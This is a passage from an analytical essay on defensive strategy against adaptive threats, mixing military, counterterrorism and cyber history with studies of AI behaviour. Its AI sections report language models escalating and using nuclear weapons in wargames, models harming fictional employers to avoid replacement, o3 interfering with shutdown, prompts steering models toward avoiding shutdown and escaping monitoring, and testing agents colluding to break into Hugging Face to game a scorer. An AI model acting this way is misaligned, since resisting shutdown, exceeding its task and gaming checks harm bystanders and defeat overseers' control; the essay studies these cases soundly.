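Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to the summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern. In a wargame between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human national security experts, and that their decisions shifted when the scenario changed. Those models are now several generations old.

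In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

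The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but happened, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the violence. Payne reports that one model was willing to launch a first strike when it saw itself as vulnerable, which resembles the fear that drove the human players.

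Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in the open-ended games but was ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. One possible explanation is the last-round problem in Salib and Goldstein's trading game, where restraint loses its value once the players know when the game will end.

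The samples are small, however. Claude's overall record of eight wins and four losses implies that it won all six games without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2's record implies that it won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. The deadlines also came with particular stories, such as a competition for resources, which may explain some of the difference. A model's win rate also doesn't measure how readily it strikes first.

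Payne's rules also included accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the move. The opponent saw the attack but couldn't know it was accidental. Real defenders often face the same uncertainty, for example when the storehouse's power line fails and the operators can't tell at first whether a storm or a saboteur caused it. A defender who has begun to expect sabotage may then act against a person for storm damage.

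Jensen and colleagues tested many more cases in a simpler format. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, which were expanded to 9,514 prompts by changing the country in the leading role and adding some sentences. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each answered every prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. GLM-4.7 had the highest combined rate, at 23%, and threatened nuclear force in 22% of its answers. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation at all, at 58%. A threat is an attempt at deterrence, while nuclear use may be action at the source, so the combined rates are weak evidence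 of how readily the models strike first.

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether danger changed the models' answers. They added a sentence saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival, and three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. But that sentence always came with another that mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, so the models may have reacted to the danger or to the suggestion. The scenarios on stopping another state's nuclear programme, which come closest to prevention, all included a sentence about a threat to survival, so there are no versions without the threat to compare them with.

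The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, though the researchers shuffled the options on each run, which may explain some of the disagreement. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might be a sensible judgement about a weak state with few other means of defence, or an imitation of what people write about North Korea.

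Language models are trained on histories of the Cold War and many thrillers, so a model that plays a risk-tolerant leader in a nuclear crisis may be imitating a familiar kind of story. This is a problem for all such simulations. The results are still relevant, because a model that controls something real could continue the same story there. But they may apply less to a model that runs a refrigerated storehouse, where there is no rival, prize or list of weapons as there is in a wargame.

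### Replacement and shutdown

Tests in which people threaten to replace a model or switch it off come closer to the original question. In Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, models from several developers worked as email assistants at fictional companies with harmless business goals. In some versions the model learned that the company would replace it, in others that the company's plans conflicted with its goal, and in a control version it learned neither. The researchers designed the scenarios so that the model could protect itself or its goal only by harming the company. Models from every developer did so at least some of the time. Some harmed the company when they were threatened with replacement but their goal was not threatened. The harmful behaviour almost disappeared in the control version.

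The result for replacement alone matters because a controller that valued only cold vaccines would have no reason to resist an equally good replacement. But the contrived setting left the models no honest way to succeed, and real assistants can usually object or ask someone. Some models also suspected a test, and Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in an evaluation. This may mean that tests understate the problem, though a model that treats the story as real may just be role-playing more fully.

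In Palisade Research's 2025 shutdown tests, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that it could continue. Critics replied that the models had been given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without being told which took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, but Palisade later found some models that still resisted under clearer wording. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behaviour but perhaps not all of it. Operators would still want to know how models behave when instructions are ambiguous, because people often give machines unclear orders.

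*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how much a short added instruction can change whether a model proposes or endorses behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and escaping monitoring. The study used 76 written scenarios and two instructions. One told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its task first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and comply with human overrides. The study tested versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and another model judged the answers.

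| Qwen3 version | Instruction to preserve its ability to act | Instruction to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no further training | 66% | 24% |
| Small, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| Small, trained for longer reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| Large, no further training | 60% | 25% |
| Large, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| Large, trained for longer reasoning | 73% | 4% |

The versions trained to follow instructions changed most, which suggests that the models were just following instructions in many of the first-column answers. The large models did slightly better than the small ones when told to comply, so greater capability didn't make them harder to control here. But the difference between 3% and 4% is a single answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps of a few percentage points.

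He did not test a neutral prompt, so we don't know from these results what the models would do if nobody mentioned shutdown or oversight. He also measured only written answers, not actions. Even so, a range from 3% to 82% for the same model is evidence against a fixed drive toward self-protection.

This flexibility is a risk if somebody else can write the instructions. Hoscilowicz points out that operators want to be able to steer a model easily toward safe behaviour, but security requires that attackers can't easily steer it away. It is hard to meet both requirements with models that anyone can download and modify. A saboteur who could add a sentence to the storehouse controller's instructions might be able to turn the controller against its operators without touching the fuel or the fence.

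## The record: how real defenders have met adaptive threats

In January 1973, American airports began using metal detectors to screen every passenger. Hijackers seized 27 American aircraft in 1972 and one in 1973. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that the screening cost an extra \$194 million over its first four years, or between \$3.24 million and \$9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred. That implies the screening deterred between 21 and 60 hijackings, but we can't tell from the estimate what the would-be hijackers did instead.

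Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for them in other kinds of attack. They had quarterly counts of each type of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each count from the recent counts of every type. They combined it with a variable that marks the date of a new policy. In a simplified version with two types, let $h_t$ be the number of hijackings in quarter $t$ and $k_t$ the number of kidnappings, and let $z_t$ be 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards:

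$$h_t = a_1 + b_1 h_{t-1} + c_1 k_{t-1} + g_1 z_t + \text{noise},$$
$$k_t = a_2 + b_2 h_{t-1} + c_2 k_{t-1} + g_2 z_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $g_1$ is negative and $g_2$ is positive, then when the detectors were introduced, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose by more than their earlier trends would explain.

Enders and Sandler found this pattern. There were fewer hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but more assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Enders later compared terrorist groups to businesses in an interview for the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. He said that if one type of attack becomes more expensive, the groups "will substitute into other similar types of attacks".

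In February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Cuba. Quarterly data can't separate the effect of this agreement from that of a policy that began in January, so the agreement may account for part of the drop in hijackings. Evidence on other policies is weaker still. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism, although it accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may displace some attacks.

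This is good evidence that attackers adapt, but much weaker evidence that they escalate, since a group that turns from hijacking to kidnapping may be trying no harder than before. The detectors may still have reduced the harm, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people at once and a kidnapping usually endangers far fewer.

The same researchers also studied an example of source action, the United States' bombing of Libya in April 1986 in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin nightclub. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) calls this kind of action a proactive or offensive countermeasure. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the raid with metal detectors, better embassy security and tougher laws, and found the detectors the most successful of the four. In their 1993 article, Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term effect from the raid or the laws.

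Their data end in 1988, less than three years after the raid. That December, a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. Nobody has established whether Libya meant the bombing as revenge. A single retaliatory raid is also a poor test of a sustained campaign to destroy a group, but in this case the defender had both options and the local one worked better.

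### Defending forward in cyberspace

The Department of Defense (2018) came to a different conclusion about computer networks. Its cyber strategy said American forces would "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source". This could include activity that fell short of armed conflict. The previous strategy, from 2015, had told them to "be prepared" to defend the country. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* (2018) calls the new mission perhaps the most significant difference between the two strategies.

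The department's reason resembles the story of the metal detectors. It said that rivals whom American power had deterred from armed conflict were instead using cyber operations to steal technology, disrupt government and threaten infrastructure. The campaigns were persistent, and China in particular was eroding American military and economic advantages through continual theft. A defender who treats each intrusion as a separate, tolerable loss may overlook the total. The department also described threats that "grow more dangerous every day", which in the cost test would mean that defence spending has to keep rising.

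But the public summary of the strategy gives no figures for that growth, or for what the same money would have achieved if spent on better protection. The department also kept local defence in the strategy, promising to make networks more secure and resilient and to pay outsiders who find weaknesses in them. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s Cyber Strategy* argues that the work on resilience should have been bolder and better funded. It describes "defend forward" as only a clearer version of an idea from 2015.

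Other critics worried about how rivals would interpret the policy. Ben Buchanan, who wrote about the policy's implications in 2018, had argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that states often break into each other's networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks to expect. A state that discovers such an intrusion can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack.

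The department has released little that would show whether the policy works. Its *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* reports "a significant number" of operations since 2018 without giving the number or the results. In one operation that became public, in autumn 2020, US Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a large network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft also obtained a court order against TrickBot's servers that autumn. It said that it and its partners had eliminated 94% of the network's critical infrastructure, but the criminals rebuilt much of it and were active again within months. Cyber Command's operation only delayed the criminals, but it may still have been worthwhile if it protected the American election that November, which was one of its aims.

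The policy has since expanded. In March 2026, the White House published a seven-page strategy that would give companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). Mondaq's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy's emphasis on offensive operations as consistent with "defend forward". RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026) describes pre-emptive disruption as a major departure from earlier strategies. It also expresses doubt that using private companies will work against states, though it says this might work against criminals. The two descriptions of the strategy can both be right, because the military had been acting at the source for years but companies had not.

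In August 2026, the administration decided to let vetted American companies carry out government-approved operations against foreign cybercriminals. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported in early September that the Pentagon was about to release a new strategy to integrate cyber operations more closely with conventional warfare. It also mentioned an apparently extensive Iran-linked campaign to get into water systems and other infrastructure. Eight years of defending forward had not stopped such intrusions, although there might have been more without it.

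Source action also competes with other work for the same people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* considers it far from certain that Cyber Command can support a war and step up separate disruption campaigns at the same time. CISA, the civilian agency responsible for protecting infrastructure, has promised an "aggressive, anticipatory" approach, but most of the measures in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) are forms of local absorption: faster detection, evicting intruders, stronger systems and backup communications.

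### Israel's strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. It called the attack pre-emptive. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had taken steps to turn it into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, had reported more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Power reactors typically need less than 5%, and weapons usually about 90%. The day before the attack, the agency's board declared that Iran was breaching its obligations.

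Iran said its programme was peaceful and that Israel had committed unlawful aggression. Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has not signed, and was due to hold another round of talks with the United States two days later. American intelligence agencies had said publicly in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although they described its stockpile of enriched uranium as unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

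Even on Israel's account, Iran did not yet have the weapon Israel feared, so the attack fits the definition of prevention better than pre-emption. Israel's supporters can reply that waiting until an attack was imminent would have been too late. The commitment problem gives this reply some force, because a nuclear-armed Iran could have broken promises it made while it was weaker. Israel also had a reason to act that summer. It had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Iran's Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, but both could recover, so a later strike might have had less chance of success.

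Iran responded with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Israel had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, so it depended on the United States, which bombed Fordow and two other sites on 22 June. A ceasefire followed two days later. The war killed about a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. The strikes destroyed equipment but left Israel and everyone else knowing less about what remained. They also did not end the conflict. A photograph in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) shows a fallen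 rocket outside Jericho in June 2026, after attacks by Iran and its Yemeni allies, the Houthis.

It can take years to judge such a strike. Many people long considered Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor a clear success. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. In the cost test, that response would mean a large $h$, the hostility that a strike creates. Nobody can yet reliably estimate $h$ for the 2025 strikes, or say whether Iran would have built a bomb if Israel had held back.

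### How rarely wars begin with pre-emption

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 interstate wars since 1816 and found three, or about 4%, in which a state attacked mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. They were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Dramatic cases make striking first look more common than this.

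Reiter thought politics was part of the explanation, because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose foreign support. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. They decided not to strike first, partly because they feared losing American support, and Israel suffered heavy early losses. Israel had struck first in a similar position six years earlier, so the same defender does not always make the same choice, even against some of the same enemies.

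Another count is much higher, but it includes preventive wars. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies between 19% and 33% of 79 major interstate wars as pre-emptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. The share was 15–18% from 1815 to 1900 and 30–39% after 1945. The two counts use different lists and definitions, so the difference between them is not a reliable count of preventive wars. Still, such a large gap suggests that fear of a rival's future strength starts more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

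The range is wide partly because prevention is harder to identify. Leaders who want territory have good reason to claim that they acted out of fear for the future, and leaders who are truly afraid may want territory too. Even by the higher estimate, about two thirds of the wars had other causes.

### Defenders who stay where they are

Banks have long faced thieves who adapt. In Britain, robberies of bank branches fell from 847 in 1992 to 66 in 2011, according to the British Bankers' Association. Banks had installed cameras, fast-rising screens and devices that stain stolen notes. Thieves also found other ways to steal. UK Finance, which represents the industry, put losses from fraud in 2024 at £1.17 billion. The banks responded by adding checks on payments and refunding many of the victims, without attacking the fraudsters' operations.

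Museums are similar. In October 2025, thieves used a truck-mounted lift to reach an upper gallery of the Louvre and left within minutes with jewels worth about €88 million. In terms of the earlier models, the museum then moved the target by sending some of its remaining jewels to a vault at the Bank of France, and it relied on a shared enforcer, the police, who looked for the thieves and made arrests.

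The police arrest bank robbers, and prisons hold them. A bank would face prosecution if it tried to do either itself. So its good behaviour doesn't show that action against the source of a threat is unnecessary.

Somali piracy is a harder test because it took place where there were few police. Around 2008, pirates began seizing large merchant ships far from any effective coastguard. Shipowners put razor wire along the decks, built strongrooms for their crews, travelled faster and eventually hired armed guards. Warships from many countries also patrolled the area and captured pirates at sea, and in 2012 a European force destroyed boats on a Somali beach. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. The patrols and the guards arrived at about the same time, so we can't say how much each contributed to the decline. The owners did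 almost nothing beyond protecting their ships, although nobody on shore could have arrested them for doing more. They also had neither the means nor much reason to occupy the Somali coast.

The American decision to let companies act against foreign hackers may provide another test. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, written after the White House released its strategy in March, notes that private "hack back" was illegal and that people had classed it with vigilante justice. If many companies now volunteer, the law was probably a large part of why they had held back. If few do, they may fear retaliation or find better software cheaper.

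States have no police above them, yet some still defend themselves for generations without striking first. Switzerland has fought no foreign war since 1815. During the Second World War, it fortified the Alps and prepared to blow up the railway tunnels that Germany used to reach Italy, so its local defence also threatened something Germany wanted. But Germany also benefited from Swiss trade and banking, and historians disagree about how much the fortifications mattered.

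Belgium was also neutral and fortified, and Germany invaded it in both world wars. In May 1940, fewer than ninety German soldiers landed by glider on the fort of Eben-Emael, one of the strongest in Europe, and disabled most of its guns within hours. The designers had prepared for a ground assault. The fort's failure supports Premise 3, that local defences eventually fail, but not Premise 4, because a Belgian attack on Germany would have failed even faster. Belgium's real alternative was help from Britain and France, which came too late.

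Restraint of this kind comes partly from weakness, and a much stronger defender might behave differently. Israel and the United States could reach their enemies, and did. A very capable AI might also find source action easier than a bank or a small country does. But strong defenders also have more resources for buffers and more to offer in a bargain. Reiter's figures include the most powerful states of the last two centuries, so the power to strike, though necessary for source action, is evidently not sufficient.

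### Going to the source of natural threats

People also act at the source of threats that have no intentions, such as smallpox. For a long time, countries protected themselves by continually vaccinating their own populations. In 1967, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate the disease worldwide. Its teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, so that the virus had no one left to infect. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

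The campaign cost about \$300 million, and a common estimate of the savings is more than \$1 billion a year, mainly from vaccination and treatment that countries no longer needed. At those figures, it paid for itself in less than four months. The cost test can therefore favour action at the source even when the threat is not growing, as it was not here, if ending the threat is cheap enough.

Smallpox could be eliminated at its source because the virus infected only humans, most cases were easy to recognize and one vaccination gave lasting protection. A campaign to eradicate malaria began in 1955 but failed, partly because the mosquitoes that carry the disease evolved resistance to insecticides. Countries that gave up on eradication kept fighting malaria with drugs and, later, bed nets because they could not eliminate the source.

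Floods raise the same choice on a smaller scale. In 1913, a flood killed more than 360 people in and around Dayton, Ohio. Rather than rely on higher walls alone, engineers also built five dams upstream, which let the river through in ordinary weather and hold back water during a storm. The dams protect every town below them, much as a patrol on the only road protects both storehouses. They also flood farmland above them, and many farmers there opposed the project. So acting far from the target can create opposition even when the threat is natural.

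Defenders have the least choice against a large asteroid, because no local buffer could absorb its impact. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger to Earth, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. The mission cost a little over \$300 million. It showed that people can move at least one small asteroid, a defence nobody could have considered a century ago.

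In all these cases, defenders acted against the source of the threat because they could reach it and expected this to take fewer resources than continued local protection, or because local protection could not work at all. The same reasons apply to a saboteur. His intelligence makes him harder to defend against, since he invents new methods, but it also makes him harder and riskier to act against, since he can hide, retaliate or recruit. Whether a threat can think is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how a defender should deal with it.

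### Outward action without an enemy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity exercises in a closed environment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to join the attack.

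Many of the agents had received impossible exercises by mistake, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would read the records of their work to check whether they had succeeded in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

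Nobody was attacking these agents or trying to take anything from them. Hugging Face was a bystander, and the scorer did not adapt to what the agents did. The agents got around an obstacle, as Barnett and Gillen expected of systems that pursue an outcome, and they did so through another company's computers. An observer who saw only the attack might have mistaken the agents for defenders striking at a threat. The incident is therefore evidence that capable agents may act far beyond their task, but not that adversaries drive them to do so.

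It also fits poorly with a strong drive toward self-protection. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Others tried to recruit agents for these experiments, choosing ones that had little of their working budget left. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the shared project and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent refused and called the plan malicious in its reasoning, which appears in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

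METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could investigate. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from what they published, though METR says it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long records to analyse and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They could not run new tests on the main model involved, and their agreement did not cover how its training had produced the behaviour. The finding about motive rests largely on what the agents wrote to each other and in their own reasoning, which is better evidence than their actions alone but may not be complete.

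The attack created opposition where there had been none. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI had to investigate its own systems. Mowshowitz described this sequence, in which a machine that has no enemy makes one by expanding. A second such incident might be harder to classify if the agents by then expected people to stop them.

### What the record leaves out

Any list of historical cases is a biased sample, because people write about events like Israel's strikes on Iran and rarely about a bank branch where nothing happened. Suppose 1,000 defenders face an adaptive threat. Twenty of them strike at the source, and every strike is recorded. The other 980 rely on local protection, and only 2% of them leave any account of it. The records will then contain about 20 cases of each, and a historian would think that about half the defenders struck, when the true share was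 2%.

The bias also affects judgements of success. People record thefts and captured forts, but a successful local defence usually leaves them nothing to report. The Louvre's guards, for example, may have deterred dozens of would-be thieves. Collections of famous failures therefore make local protection look weaker than it is, which makes Premise 3 look stronger.

Other errors bias the record in the opposite direction. Governments keep many cyber operations secret, so the public record undercounts cyber strikes. If someone removed a threat early and quietly, the record may never show that it was a threat. Defenders who fell to an attack because they waited too long can't always leave an account of their reasoning, although states usually leave archives.

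One remedy is to choose cases by the threat instead of by the response. Enders and Sandler partly did this by counting attacks of every type over twenty years, whatever governments were doing at the time. Reiter's figure has the opposite limitation. It is the share of wars that began with pre-emption, so it leaves out dangerous moments that didn't lead to war. Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, who direct a long-running project on international crises, catalogued 278 crises between 1929 and 1979. Two of Reiter's three wars began in those years, so fewer than one crisis in a hundred led to a pre-emptive war. In many of those crises neither side could have gained by striking first, so the rate among defenders who were really tempted to strike must have been higher.
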